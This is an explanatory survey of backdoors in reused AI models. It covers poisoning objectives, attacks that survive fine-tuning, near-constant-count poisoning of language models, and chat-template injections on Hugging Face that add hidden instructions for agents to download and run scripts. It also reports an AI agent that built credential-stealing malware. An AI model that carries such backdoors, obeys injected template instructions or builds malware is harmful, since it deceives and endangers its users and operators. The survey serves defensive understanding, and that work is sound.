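# Backdoors in Reused AI Models: White-Box and Black-Box Defences

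## What a backdoored model is and what a defender can see of it

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that an attacker has trained or edited into a machine-learning model. The model works as its users expect unless the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger, which makes the model produce an output the attacker chose in advance, called the target. The trigger can be a sticker on a road sign, a tone in a recording or a phrase in a prompt, and the target can be a class label or a passage of text. Many researchers call a backdoor a "trojan".

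Backdoors matter most where people use models they did not train themselves. Most users lack the data and computing power to train a large model, so they rent, download or adapt one. An outsider can then plant a backdoor through the training data, the rented training process or the finished model (Wang, Hassan and Akhtar, 2022, *A Survey of Neural Trojan Attacks and Defenses in Deep Learning*).

### A traffic sign with a green square

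*An Adaptive Black-box Defense against Trojan Attacks (TROJDEF)* (Liu, Khreishah and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a traffic-sign classifier in a self-driving car. The classifier labels ordinary signs correctly, but it labels a "No Entry" sign as "Turn Left" when the sign has a small green square stuck on it.

To build such a model, the attacker trains it on clean and triggered images together. Write x for an image, y for its true label, t for the trigger, yₜ for the target label and θ for the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The loss L measures how badly the model's output fits a given label. The usual choice is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to that label, so a probability of 0.99 costs 0.01 and a probability of 0.01 costs 4.6. The poisoned training objective is then a sum of two losses:

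θ′ = arg min over θ of [ L(x, y, θ) + L(x + t, yₜ, θ) ]

The first term is the ordinary training loss on clean images with their true labels. The second is the loss on images with the trigger added and the target label. The training data thus includes a "No Entry" sign with its true label and the same image with a green square added and the label "Turn Left". The two images differ only in the square, so both losses can be small only if the model responds to the square. Because the attacker adds the square to many kinds of sign, it predicts "Turn Left" better than anything else in those images. Reducing one loss hardly interferes with reducing the other, because clean images contain no green square.

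An attacker needs to stamp only a small share of the training data. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that the most common poisoning rates in the experiments were 1% and 5% of the training set. Some backdoors send all stamped inputs to one class, but *DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) also describes attacks that shift inputs from each class to a different wrong class, and attacks that work only on inputs from one chosen class.

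A careful buyer would measure the model's accuracy on labelled test images. That checks the first term of the objective but not the second, because no test image carries the trigger. Liu and colleagues trained four traffic-sign classifiers with different triggers. All four labelled between 99.8% and 99.9% of clean signs correctly and assigned 100% of triggered signs to the target class. Cruder poisoning, meant to degrade a model overall, is usually visible in its ordinary performance figures, according to the US standards agency NIST (2025).

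Guessing at triggers is a poor defence. A black-and-white patch of four by four pixels has 65,536 possible patterns and can be placed in 841 positions in a 32-by-32 image. That makes about 55 million candidates, even without varying colour, size or shape, and the tester would have to try each one on several images.

### Backdoors and adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input altered, often imperceptibly, to exploit a weakness that an untampered model already has and make it give a wrong answer. A backdoor attacker creates the weakness by tampering with the model, then exploits it by putting a trigger in the input. According to NIST, backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training and test data. The same trigger also works across inputs, whereas a typical adversarial alteration is made for one image.

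That last difference does not always hold, because universal adversarial perturbations are fixed patterns that fool an untampered model on many inputs. *CUBA* (2025) therefore distinguishes the two attacks by whether they permanently change the model's parameters, as a backdoor attack does. But a defender who finds a pattern that pushes images into one class cannot tell from the pattern alone whether it is a backdoor trigger or an adversarial perturbation. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) gives the example of an altered cat image that a model classifies as a dog. The alteration may have exploited the backdoor, or it may have added features that the model associates with dogs.

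Popovic and colleagues argue that any pattern that reliably forces one output is a vulnerability, whether it is deliberate or accidental. This view is adequate for a developer deciding whether to install a model, but less useful to anyone who wants to accuse the supplier. NIST cites a theoretical result that backdoors are indistinguishable from naturally occurring features unless one assumes something about the attack. Defences do make such assumptions, for example that the trigger is small or that it is the strongest feature in the data.

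### The ladder of access

What a defender can try depends on what the defender can see, and the levels of access form a ladder.

With the least access, a defender can send an input and get back only a label or, from a language model, some text. Customers of hosted models are often in this position. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), who built a backdoor detector for speech models that works from labels alone, say in *STEP* that a bare label is the standard output of most commercial prediction services. Outside auditors tend to have no more access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes most current third-party evaluations as typically limited to queries and outputs, with no view of the internals.

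At the next level of access, the service also returns the probability of each possible output, which makes it easier to search for a trigger by trial and error. Suppose some pattern raises the probability of "Turn Left" from 2% to 10%, but the model still outputs "No Entry". A defender who sees only labels would miss this progress. Popovic and colleagues had this problem in their own search. The share of images classified as the target does not change until some label flips, so they used a continuous substitute to guide the search. They had in mind a developer who receives a model as an online service or as a sealed executable, which the developer can run but not inspect.

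The third rung adds activations, the intermediate values a model computes during a forward pass (one run from input to output). With these, the defender can look for inputs whose answers look right but were computed in an unusual way. An auditor can see activations without possessing the model. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) discusses controlled interfaces through which a company shows outsiders some internal states while keeping the weights on its own servers.

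A gradient measures how much a model's output would change with a small change to each number in the input. A 32-by-32 colour image consists of 3,072 numbers. To learn how each one affects the target class's probability, a defender without gradients has to change them one at a time and query the model after each change. A single backward pass through the model computes all 3,072 effects. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model in a usable format has the weights and can compute gradients.

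With the most access, the defender has both the model's weights and those of a reference model, a trusted clean copy. Subtracting one set of weights from the other limits the search to what has changed. The developer is the most likely to be able to do this, using versions saved before a suspect round of training. People who download a model rarely can, since anyone who had a clean copy of the same model would generally just use it. Some detection methods instead require a collection of clean and backdoored models to train a detector, which takes more resources. According to NIST, one such method needs thousands of models.

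*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) describes a scenario in which an AI assistant at a financial advice firm starts to steer clients towards a fraudulent product. Investigators' access determines what they can check. The company that made the model can test whether the cause was poisoned data used in fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). The firm can examine its logs and prompts but cannot inspect the model. A regulator who sees only the outputs has to infer the cause from the assistant's behaviour, and can be less sure of the answer.

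A defender's level of access to a model is usually classed as white-box or black-box. With white-box access, the defender can read the weights and internal states and compute gradients. With black-box access, the defender can only send inputs and read outputs. Authors draw the boundary in different places, and many add a grey-box class in between. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) counts even access to output probabilities as grey-box. Other authors reserve "white-box" for defenders who also have the training data.

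| Source | Output probabilities | Activations only | Weights and gradients, but no training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | black-box | white-box | white-box |
| Casper and colleagues | grey-box | grey-box | white-box |
| Wang and colleagues | black-box | grey-box | grey-box |
| Abad and colleagues | black-box | grey-box | grey-box |

So an ordinary user who downloads an open-weight model has white-box access by two of these definitions and grey-box access by the other two. A claim that a defence "works in the black-box setting" means little unless we know what the method requires, including whether it needs clean data. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Beyond Small Patches*, treat a set of clean validation images as a grey-box resource, while Abad and colleagues assume that every defender has one, regardless of their access to the model.

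### Scanning, filtering and repair

Defences do three jobs. Model scanning checks a model for a backdoor before anyone uses it. Input filtering checks each input for a trigger while the model is in use. Repair changes the model so that its backdoor no longer works.

Popovic and colleagues insist on scanning the model in safety-critical systems, because a filter can't detect the trigger until an attacker is already using it. The advantage of a filter is that it works without first deciding whether the model is backdoored, and some filters need only the model's outputs. A related defence cleans the input instead of blocking it. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's method divides an image into regions, paints over them one at a time and checks whether the label changes. It then removes the regions that affected the label and classifies what is left. It has to skip large regions, because painting over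 the main object would change the label of a clean image too.

Repairing a model requires the most access. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) assumes that the defender has the model's parameters and a small data set from the same distribution as the training data. A customer of a hosted model cannot change its weights, and can only use filters, report the problem to the provider or stop using the model.

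Someone who reuses a finished model can use only some of the published defences. Nearly 60% of the defences that Abad and colleagues surveyed work after training. Another third work during training, when the eventual user is usually not involved.

### Counting the errors

A backdoored model's clean accuracy is the share of clean inputs it classifies correctly. Its attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs it assigns to the target class. Papers differ on whether this rate should count images that already belong to the target class. If they are counted, a model with no backdoor and ten equally common classes has an attack success rate of about 10%. The choice hardly matters when the rate is near 100%, but it does matter when reporting how far a repair has lowered it.

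A filter has two error rates. The false acceptance rate is the share of triggered inputs that it lets through, and the false rejection rate is the share of clean inputs that it blocks. Suppose a filter gives each input a suspicion score and blocks everything above 0.55. Five clean inputs score 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, and four triggered ones score 0.5, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. The filter blocks one of the five clean inputs, a false rejection rate of 20%, and lets through one of the four triggered inputs, a false acceptance rate of 25%. With a threshold of 0.45, it would block every triggered input but still block one clean input. With a threshold of 0.65, it would block no clean inputs but still let one triggered input through.

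AUROC summarizes the scores without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a random bad case scores higher than a random clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The example has 20 such pairs, and the triggered input scores higher in 19 of them, which gives 0.95. The same measure works for model scanning, which scores whole models instead of inputs.

In practice, a defender has clean inputs but no triggered ones, so they must set the filter's threshold using clean inputs alone. Liu and colleagues set theirs so that each filter rejects 1% of clean inputs, then compare the filters by their false acceptance rates. Even at that rate, if 10 of a system's 100,000 daily inputs carry a trigger, the filter rejects about 1,000 clean inputs a day to catch at most 10 triggered ones.

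A repair has to be judged on clean accuracy as well as attack success rate, because a trigger also stops working when the repair ruins the model. Abad and colleagues found that only about 48% of the defences presented at AI conferences, and 39% of those at security conferences, came with clean accuracy figures. In their experiments on ImageNet-1K, a collection of over a million photographs in a thousand classes, only one of the defences they tested kept accuracy high and attack success near zero. The others either left the backdoor working or badly reduced the model's accuracy. The successful defence is applied before training begins, so someone who downloads a finished model cannot use it.

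## BadNets and the backdoors that survive fine-tuning

Some users pay another company to train a model for them. Others download a trained model and retrain part of it for a new task, which is called transfer learning. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) showed that a backdoor can reach the user either way.

### Outsourced training

In the outsourced case, the user sends the trainer a data set and a description of the network, such as the number and size of its layers, and the trainer sends back the weights. The user tests the model on images that the trainer never had, and rejects it if its accuracy is too low. A malicious trainer can do anything during training except change the network's structure, so the same layers have to both classify images and detect the trigger.

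Gu and colleagues first tried the attack on handwritten digits, with one or a few bright pixels in a corner as the trigger. One network misread more than 99% of triggered images as the next digit up. Its error rate on clean digits was 0.48%, compared with 0.50% for a network trained without the backdoor.

They then trained a detector on 8,612 images of US traffic signs to sort them into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. They made three backdoored versions, each with its own trigger about the size of a sticky note. Each trigger was meant to make the detector classify a stop sign as a speed-limit sign.

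| Model | Accuracy on clean signs | Triggered stop signs labelled as speed limits |
|---|---|---|
| Honestly trained | 90.0% | not measured |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 90.3% |
| Picture of a bomb | 87.1% | 94.2% |
| Picture of a flower | 90.2% | 93.7% |

The bomb model recognised only 76.3% of clean speed-limit signs, while the backdoor-free model recognised 88.3%. This gap is a clue to the backdoor that does not show up in the averages, but a user who has outsourced the training has no backdoor-free model for comparison. Gu and colleagues also stuck a yellow note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it. A backdoored model labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

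In another version, the trigger was meant to cause any wrong label rather than a fixed one. This version's accuracy was 86.4% on clean signs and 1.3% on signs with the yellow square. Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons in its last convolutional layer that were active only when the square was present.

### From American to Swedish signs

The early, convolutional layers of an image classifier detect edges, colours and shapes, and the final, fully connected layers turn these into a label. Someone who adapts a classifier to a similar task often leaves the convolutional layers unchanged and retrains only the rest. Gu and colleagues did this with their backdoored US traffic-sign model. They retrained its three fully connected layers from scratch on clean Swedish images to recognise five categories of sign.

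| Swedish model built from | Clean signs | Signs with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Honest US model | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| Backdoored US model | 74.9% | 61.6% |
| Backdoored US model, strengthened | 68.3% | 45.1% |

A user choosing by clean accuracy would have picked the backdoored model. The trigger lowered that model's accuracy by 13.3 percentage points, compared with 2.5 for the model without a backdoor. Gu and colleagues also strengthened the backdoor by making the trigger-detecting neurons respond more strongly before releasing the model. The 25% drop in accuracy in the paper's abstract comes from this strengthened version, which was also less accurate on clean signs.

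The model's output for an image x is h(g(x)), where g is the frozen layers and h is the layers that the user retrains. The user inherits the backdoor because retraining doesn't change g, which contains the neurons that detect the yellow square. Gu and colleagues confirmed that the same neurons responded to the trigger in the Swedish model.

Training h on clean data also can't make it ignore those neurons. In ordinary gradient training, the correction to a weight is proportional to the activation it multiplies. Suppose the score for "warning sign" is 2 × (triangle neuron) + 0.5 × (yellow-square neuron). On clean signs the yellow-square neuron outputs 0, so the correction to the 0.5 weight is also 0, and the weight stays at its random starting value. When a triggered sign makes that neuron output 10, the neuron adds 5 to the score.

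These leftover weights are arbitrary, which would explain why the trigger made the Swedish model less accurate without making it give one chosen answer. An attacker who wants a particular answer from the adapted model needs a different backdoor design.

### Routes in

Gu and colleagues looked most closely at attacks through shared models. The most popular source of pre-trained models at the time was the Caffe Model Zoo, which listed 39 models. An attacker could edit its wiki to add a model or redirect a link, break into a server that held the weights, or swap the file during an unencrypted download. Some entries gave a hash, a short fingerprint that lets users check that they have the file the publisher posted, though this doesn't protect them if the publisher is the attacker. Gu and colleagues found 22 entries without a hash. For another model, the file did not match its hash, and none of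 the 24 comments on its page mentioned this. The model's author had probably forgotten to update the hash, but the lack of comments suggests that few users checked it.

Outsourced trainers have the most control, since they choose the training data and set the weights. Insiders can have nearly as much control. Yao, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Regula Sub-rosa*, mention employees responsible for training and outside suppliers of training data, and suggest that an insider could also replace the online copy of a popular model.

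In joint training, several parties contribute to one model. In federated learning, the best-known form, they keep their raw data private, so no one can inspect everyone's examples. Gu and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on joint training in which an attacker who poisoned 10% of the data made the model misclassify a chosen class 99% of the time. That attack had no trigger, so unlike a backdoor, it would probably have shown up in an ordinary accuracy test.

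### Attacks on finished models

Many publishers release a model but not its training data. *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks* (Liu, Ma et al., 2018) showed that an attacker can insert a backdoor without that data. The method uses the model to design a trigger pattern that strongly activates a few internal neurons. It also generates artificial inputs from the model to replace the missing data. Retraining on these inputs links the activated neurons to the attacker's target output while preserving the model's ordinary behaviour.

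They tested the attack on models for recognising faces, speech, age and the sentiment of sentences, and on one that steered a simulated car. The four recognition models lost between 0.2 and 3.5 percentage points of accuracy, and the trigger worked on 90.8% to 100% of inputs from their original data sets. The car ran off the road when a particular sign stood at the roadside. On a laptop, the attack took under two hours for the driving model and more than three days for the face recogniser. A cruder attack, which retrained the face recogniser on public photographs with the trigger added, succeeded on only 36% of triggered images from the original data.

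This attack targets an output the model already has. If a company downloads a celebrity-recognition model and adapts it to recognise its own staff, it replaces the celebrities' names, including the one the attack targets.

Yao and colleagues designed a "latent backdoor", which targets an output that the model does not have yet. Suppose the attacker wants to be mistaken for a particular employee. The attacker alters the celebrity model so that, at an internal layer, any face with the trigger produces the same features as a photograph of that employee. The employee's name is not yet among the model's outputs, so a scan that checks each output for a backdoor finds nothing. When the company adds the employee and retrains the last layers, it completes the backdoor by teaching the model to connect those features to the employee's name.

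With at most 50 images of the target, the attack succeeded on 96.6% of triggered inputs in digit recognition and on all of them in traffic-sign, face and iris recognition. With a single image, average success rates ranged from 47% for digits to 92% for faces. In face recognition, the adapted models' clean accuracy fell from 97.4% to 91.8%, which a careful user might notice, although Yao and colleagues describe clean accuracy as comparable to that of models without the backdoor. It was comparable in the other three tasks.

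A serious weakness of latent backdoors is that they depend on the user leaving certain layers frozen. Yao and colleagues put one in the 14th layer of a 16-layer face model, and its success rate fell to 0% whenever the user retrained any earlier layer. The attacker can reduce this risk by recommending in the documentation which layers to freeze. This advice would not look suspicious, since tutorials from Google and Facebook at the time suggested retraining only the last layer. Retraining every layer can also make a model less accurate. People use transfer learning because they have little data, and the face model became less accurate on clean images as Yao and colleagues retrained more of its layers.

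In *BadEncoder*, Jia, Liu and Gong (2021) moved the backdoor into an image encoder, a model that turns an image into a list of numbers called a feature vector. Users keep the encoder as it is and train small classifiers on its vectors, so one encoder can serve many tasks. The altered encoder gives any image with the trigger nearly the same vector as a reference picture of the target class, such as a truck. Images without the trigger get nearly the same vectors as before.

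Across six pairings of encoder and task, 95.0% to 99.7% of triggered images were classified as the target class, and clean accuracy mostly changed by no more than one percentage point. The attack also worked on encoders released by Google and OpenAI. Its success depended heavily on the reference picture. One photograph of a truck gave a success rate of 99.7%, another 11.6% and a third 0.2%. The user's classifier has to recognise the reference picture as a truck, or triggered images will be assigned to some other class. Using all three photographs together gave a success rate of 99.2%.

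### When the user retrains the whole model

*Model Supply Chain Poisoning* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), presented at the 2025 Web Conference, tested what happens when the user fine-tunes every layer. Inactive neurons no longer protect the backdoor in this case, because retraining also changes the earlier weights that make those neurons respond to the trigger. Across three models and six tasks, BadEncoder's success rate was below 10% in 13 of the 18 combinations.

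Their own attack, TransTroj, succeeded at least 91% of the time in all 18. Its trigger moves an image's features towards those of the target class, such as "dog", even before the attacker changes any of the model's weights. The user's own pictures of dogs then help to preserve the backdoor during fine-tuning. The trigger is a faint change to every pixel, so it suits an attacker who can alter the image file better than one who has to put a sticker on a sign.

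Wang, Liu and colleagues also tried resetting some of the model's last layers before fine-tuning. The attack remained effective until they reset the last four convolutional layers, when its success rate fell from 99.7% to 32.9%. The model's clean accuracy also fell, from 88.3% to 79.5%.

All these attackers want the backdoor to survive fine-tuning. *Dormant Backdoor*, by Li, Wang and colleagues (AAAI 2026), describes an attack in which fine-tuning activates the backdoor. Before releasing the model, the attacker simulates a user's fine-tuning on a public data set, then adjusts the weights so that the trigger does nothing in the released model but works after the expected changes. Another term in the training objective keeps the released model's outputs close to those of a clean model.

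Li and colleagues prepared the attack with ImageNet photographs and then fine-tuned the model on five other data sets. The trigger succeeded on 0.1% to 0.6% of images before fine-tuning and on more than 99% afterwards. The success rate of a BadNets-type backdoor, by contrast, fell from above 91% to between 4% and 64%. The dormant backdoor also succeeded at least 94% of the time in tests with several kinds of fine-tuning, including full retraining of the model and LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights called an adapter.

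Seven detection methods failed to flag the model. Li and colleagues explain that these methods look for an active backdoor, and this one stays inactive until the user fine-tunes the model. This is a good reason to distrust a scan made at download, but not to expect the same scan to fail after fine-tuning. All the experiments used versions of CLIP, OpenAI's model for matching images with text, so they do not show whether the attack works on chatbots.

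### What the attacker has to know

| Attack | What the attacker must know or guess about the victim's task | What the attacker must have |
|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues, outsourced training | the whole task, which the victim describes | the victim's training data |
| Gu and colleagues, Swedish signs | that it resembles the original task | data for the original task |
| Liu, Ma and colleagues | an existing output that the victim will use | the finished model |
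| Yao and colleagues | a class the victim will add, and which layers will stay frozen | one or more images of that class, and images from a similar task |
| Jia and colleagues | a class in the task, and that the encoder will stay frozen | a clean encoder, one or more images of the class, and unlabelled images |
| Wang, Liu and colleagues | a class in the task | a clean model, about ten images of the class, and unlabelled images |
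| Li and colleagues | a common concept among the classes, and that the victim will fine-tune in a usual way | a clean model and a public data set |

Authors disagree about what counts as prior knowledge. Wang, Liu and colleagues list BadEncoder and their own attack as needing none, because the attacker never sees the victim's data. Li and colleagues make the same claim for their attack, and criticise earlier attacks of this kind for needing the victim's data or data that closely matches it. That criticism is a little unfair to Yao and colleagues, who photographed stop signs in the street with smartphones and still had a 100% success rate against a model trained on a separate collection of US signs.

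An attacker who wants a particular answer still has to choose one that the victim's model can give. It is easier to predict that a model will recognise stop signs than that it will recognise an employee of a particular company. The attacker can also put several targets in one model. Wang, Liu and colleagues used five, each meant for a different task, and all five worked at least 98% of the time. When Yao and colleagues targeted nine politicians at once, the success rate fell to 60%.

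### How little poison is enough

Attackers who can't alter a model directly may still be able to add to its training data, because developers of language models collect much of their text from the public web, where anyone can publish. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that an attacker needs about the same number of poisoned samples however large the training set is. Researchers had previously described the attacker's task as controlling some percentage of the text, which would make large models very hard to poison.

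They trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights) from scratch, giving larger models proportionally more text. The poisoned documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. One hundred poisoned documents were too few, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. At the 1% poisoning rate common in the experiments Abad and colleagues surveyed, the attacker would have needed about 1.5 million documents of the same length.

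The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. For a given number of poisoned examples, increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 barely changed the attack's success rate.

These behaviours are narrow, and a more complicated one may need more than 250. In a separate experiment with a trigger that switched the model's language, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive the safety training that companies give a model before release.

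Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that adding clean data to poisoned training data can make a backdoor much stronger. They told a language model, Qwen3-8B, to answer only in German, and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The 5,000 resulting lists contained no German words. A copy of the original model fine-tuned on only these lists never answered ordinary questions in German. They then mixed the same lists with 100,000 clean ones, which the model had written for other users without the German instruction. A copy trained on the mixture answered in German 72% of the time when the question mentioned Michael, and never when it did not.

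Training for as many steps on the poisoned lists alone produced no German, so longer training was not the cause. Clarke and colleagues suggest a simple regression model in which the tendency to speak German is a × (number task) + b × (Michael). Every poisoned example includes both the number task and Michael, so these examples determine only the sum of the weights, say a + b = 1. In their account, training on them alone gives most of that weight to the task. The clean examples include the task but neither Michael nor the tendency, so adding them pushes a towards 0 and b towards 1. An ordinary question that mentions Michael involves no number task, so only b affects the tendency to speak German.

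Clarke and colleagues found a similar effect in an image classifier. They put a white patch on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all as 7. The resulting model classified 9.8% of patched images of other digits as 7. When the researchers added 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch, the figure rose to 60.5%.

The effect was strongest when the clean examples closely matched the poisoned ones in task and format, and unrelated instruction data weakened it. Clean data is not always necessary, since Google's Gemma-3-4b-it answered in German 74% of the time in one run after training only on 100,000 poisoned lists. Clarke and colleagues mixed the clean and poisoned data in a single round of training, so their result does not contradict the finding that later clean training can weaken a backdoor.

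One way to check a data set is to fine-tune a test model on it and look for bad behaviour. The poisoned lists would have passed that test, but a user who then combined them with clean examples of the same task could have created the backdoor without further help from the attacker.

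## What has been found on public model hubs

Researchers built all the backdoored models described so far. Hugging Face, the largest public hub for sharing AI models, is the obvious place to look for what real attackers upload. On 26 November 2026 it had 3,273,389 public model repositories, each a folder of files for one model. In *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, Düzgün (2026) reports scanning all of them on behalf of the security site Malspark and finding five malicious models. By the next day these had 2,428 downloads in total. Hugging Face counts downloads, not people, so the "2400+ victims" in the title is an upper limit.

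All five were language models in the GGUF format, which packs everything needed to run a model on a home computer into one file. The file includes the chat template, a short program that adds text around each prompt, for example to mark where the user's turn begins. The attackers altered the templates of all five models and appended a hidden program to two of the files. Neither change involved the learned weights.

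### A hidden program and a hidden instruction

The two models with an appended program came from an account named Mir2k. The program gives an attacker remote control of a Windows computer. Software for running GGUF models reads only the parts of a file listed in the file's header, so it ignored the program and the models worked normally. Their templates were clean at first, but four days after creating the repositories, the attacker changed them so that the models would begin every answer with a command for the user to run. Loading the models does no harm, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), but a user who pastes the command into a terminal extracts the program and starts it.

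An account named timdedid uploaded the other three. When a user's message contained the words "What is", their template added a hidden instruction to download and run a script. Only an AI agent with permission to run commands can carry out that instruction.

Fogel, Cohen and colleagues' *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) had already tested this kind of attack on 18 models. They added fewer than ten lines to each template. The new lines search the user's latest message for a trigger phrase and, if it is there, put the attacker's instruction at the top of the prompt, ahead of any instructions from the company running the model. Without the trigger, the template produces the same text as before. In one test, the hidden instruction was to give subtly wrong answers, and the models' average accuracy on factual questions fell from 90% to 15%. In another, the models inserted the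 attacker's web addresses more than 80% of the time.

A model with a backdoor in its template looks the same to a user as one with a backdoor in its weights, but the two need different defences. A scan of the weights will find nothing because the weights are clean, and a filter that checks only the user's message will miss the attacker's instruction because the template adds it separately. Replacing the template removes the hidden behaviour completely.

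Düzgün's scan covered 572,184 templates, according to ThreatRoundup, and did not run any of the models. An undated audit named *Canary* found 24 malicious templates in 185,000 GGUF models, about 15 times the rate in Düzgün's scan. Malicious templates were rare in both audits, and the rates may differ because the auditors looked at different times or defined "malicious" differently.

### Models that run code when loaded

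Other attackers don't need the user to do anything after loading the model. On 24 November 2026 an account published what it described as a tuned version of Llama 3.2, a language model from Meta. Instead of weights, the files contained code for stealing credentials. The security company JFrog discovered the attack. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) lists three ways the code could start. The attacker had put the code in Python files that some users allow to run during loading, in weight files of an unsafe type, and in the chat template. Current versions of the usual software block the weight files and the template by default, but a user who allows the Python files to run has no such protection.

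An AI agent had built the fake model. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the agent ran the code on its own machine, which published its API key and database password. Five hours later the same account uploaded another fake model, this time with no weight files, and Hugging Face showed no warning. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

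A campaign that began in September 2026 reached more people. Antipov (2026) reports in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* that the company Pluto Security found 31 malicious repositories from seven accounts. The repositories were disguised as small test versions of Qwen2, a Chinese language model, and together had more than 32,000 downloads. The most popular one, with 28,412 downloads, contained no model, and its script installed a program that mined cryptocurrency on the victim's graphics cards. Hugging Face removed the first accounts after complaints, but 19 new repositories appeared within days.

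Pluto estimated that the attacker's main wallet had received about $5,000. That is a small sum for 32,000 downloads, many of which probably infected nothing. Users often treat a high download count as a sign that a model is safe, as Fogel and colleagues point out, but an attacker may be able to inflate it. HiddenLayer, another security company, suspected that the count had been inflated for a repository that copied the description of an OpenAI release almost word for word and installed a password stealer.

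News reports on these attacks often use "backdoor" in an older sense, for a program that lets an intruder into a computer. This kind of backdoor doesn't involve triggers or targets, and some of the fake Qwen2 models installed one.

### What formats, scans and signatures can establish

A download can carry an attack in the code that loads the model, the chat template, an adapter (a small file of weight changes) or the weights. The usual checks cover some of these parts better than others.

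| Part | What a safe file format prevents | What a malware scan can find |
|---|---|---|
| Loading code | code inside weight files, but not separate Python files | known malware |
| Chat template | nothing, since the template is meant to be there | attempts to run code, but not misleading instructions |
| Adapter | code inside the file | code inside the file, but not learned behaviour |
| Weights | code inside the file | code inside the file, but not learned behaviour |

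The older pickle format can store instructions that run when someone opens the file. *Malicious ML Model Report* (Ali, May 2026) described a repository of supposed adapter weights in this format. Opening the files ran commands, collected information about the computer and connected to outside servers. Hugging Face had flagged the repository as unsafe, but anyone could still download it.

Safetensors, a newer format, holds the weights as plain numbers. Its loader also rejects a file with extra bytes at the end, so Mir2k's hidden program would not have worked in that format. Safetensors does not help when the attacker puts the code in a separate Python file, as in the Qwen2 campaign. Hugging Face's Transformers library is meant to run such files only if the user turns on the "trust_remote_code" setting. But in June 2026 Pluto disclosed a flaw that let a malicious configuration file run code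 even with the setting off, as SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code* (2026) reports.

Malware scanners mostly look for known threats. Picklescan, a scanner that Hugging Face uses, checks files against a list of dangerous functions. ReversingLabs notes that researchers found unlisted functions that could start malicious code, and that Picklescan could not properly scan broken pickle files. Two other scanners on the hub missed the most popular fake Qwen2 model because they looked for known malware and risky file types and did not analyse what the Python code would do. Mir2k compressed the hidden program in one of its models, which removed the patterns that antivirus software recognises.

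Templates are a separate problem, because an attack through a template doesn't need to run any code on the user's computer. JFrog knows of only one case in which loading a GGUF file could run code from its template, and updating the affected library fixes it. The attacks described by Düzgün and by Fogel and colleagues still work on updated software, because they only add text to a prompt. Fogel and colleagues uploaded their altered templates to Hugging Face, and none of its automatic scans flagged them.

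But templates, unlike weights, are short and people can read them. In April 2026 Hugging Face had more than 1.8 million GGUF files in about 180,000 repositories, with only 3,130 distinct templates among them. A hub could review that many by hand and flag any upload with an unfamiliar template.

A matching checksum, or hash, shows that the user has the file the publisher posted. A digital signature also shows that the holder of a particular key approved it. Both would help if an intruder replaced a model on the hub. This is a realistic worry, since intruders broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 and stole cloud credentials. The company found no evidence that they had changed any public models, according to eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*. If the files had been signed, users could have checked this themselves.

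Neither check tests how the model behaves, as Tanveer notes in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026). An honest publisher can unknowingly sign a backdoored model, for instance after fine-tuning a model that someone else had poisoned. The original developer's signature is also of little use for most GGUF files, because developers usually release full-size weights and volunteers convert them into smaller GGUF files. Conversion changes the file, so the original checksum no longer matches and the user has to trust the volunteer as well.

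### Demonstrations with weights and adapters

In 2023, the French company Mithril Security gave a well-known early demonstration called PoisonGPT. It edited the weights of GPT-J-6B, an open language model, so that the model named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. It then uploaded the model under a misspelled version of EleutherAI, the name of the original developer. The edited model performed almost as well as the original on a standard benchmark. PoisonGPT was not strictly a backdoor, because it would give the false answer to anyone who asked the right question, with no secret trigger needed.

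PoisonGPT used an editing method named ROME, which Tanveer lists among the forerunners of newer attacks with triggers. Tanveer changed roughly 5,600 of the 2.78 billion weights in Microsoft's Phi-2 model, or about 0.0002%, and finding the change took 332 seconds. The edited model printed a short marker when given the trigger. On eight ordinary prompts, its most likely next word always matched the original model's. Eight prompts are a very small test, though, and printing a marker is much easier than writing malicious code that a programmer would accept.

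AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes a more realistic target. Its author used an adapter to put the same kind of backdoor into five open-weight models. Whenever the author asked them to change the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, the models inserted potentially malicious code. They behaved normally on every other task tested.

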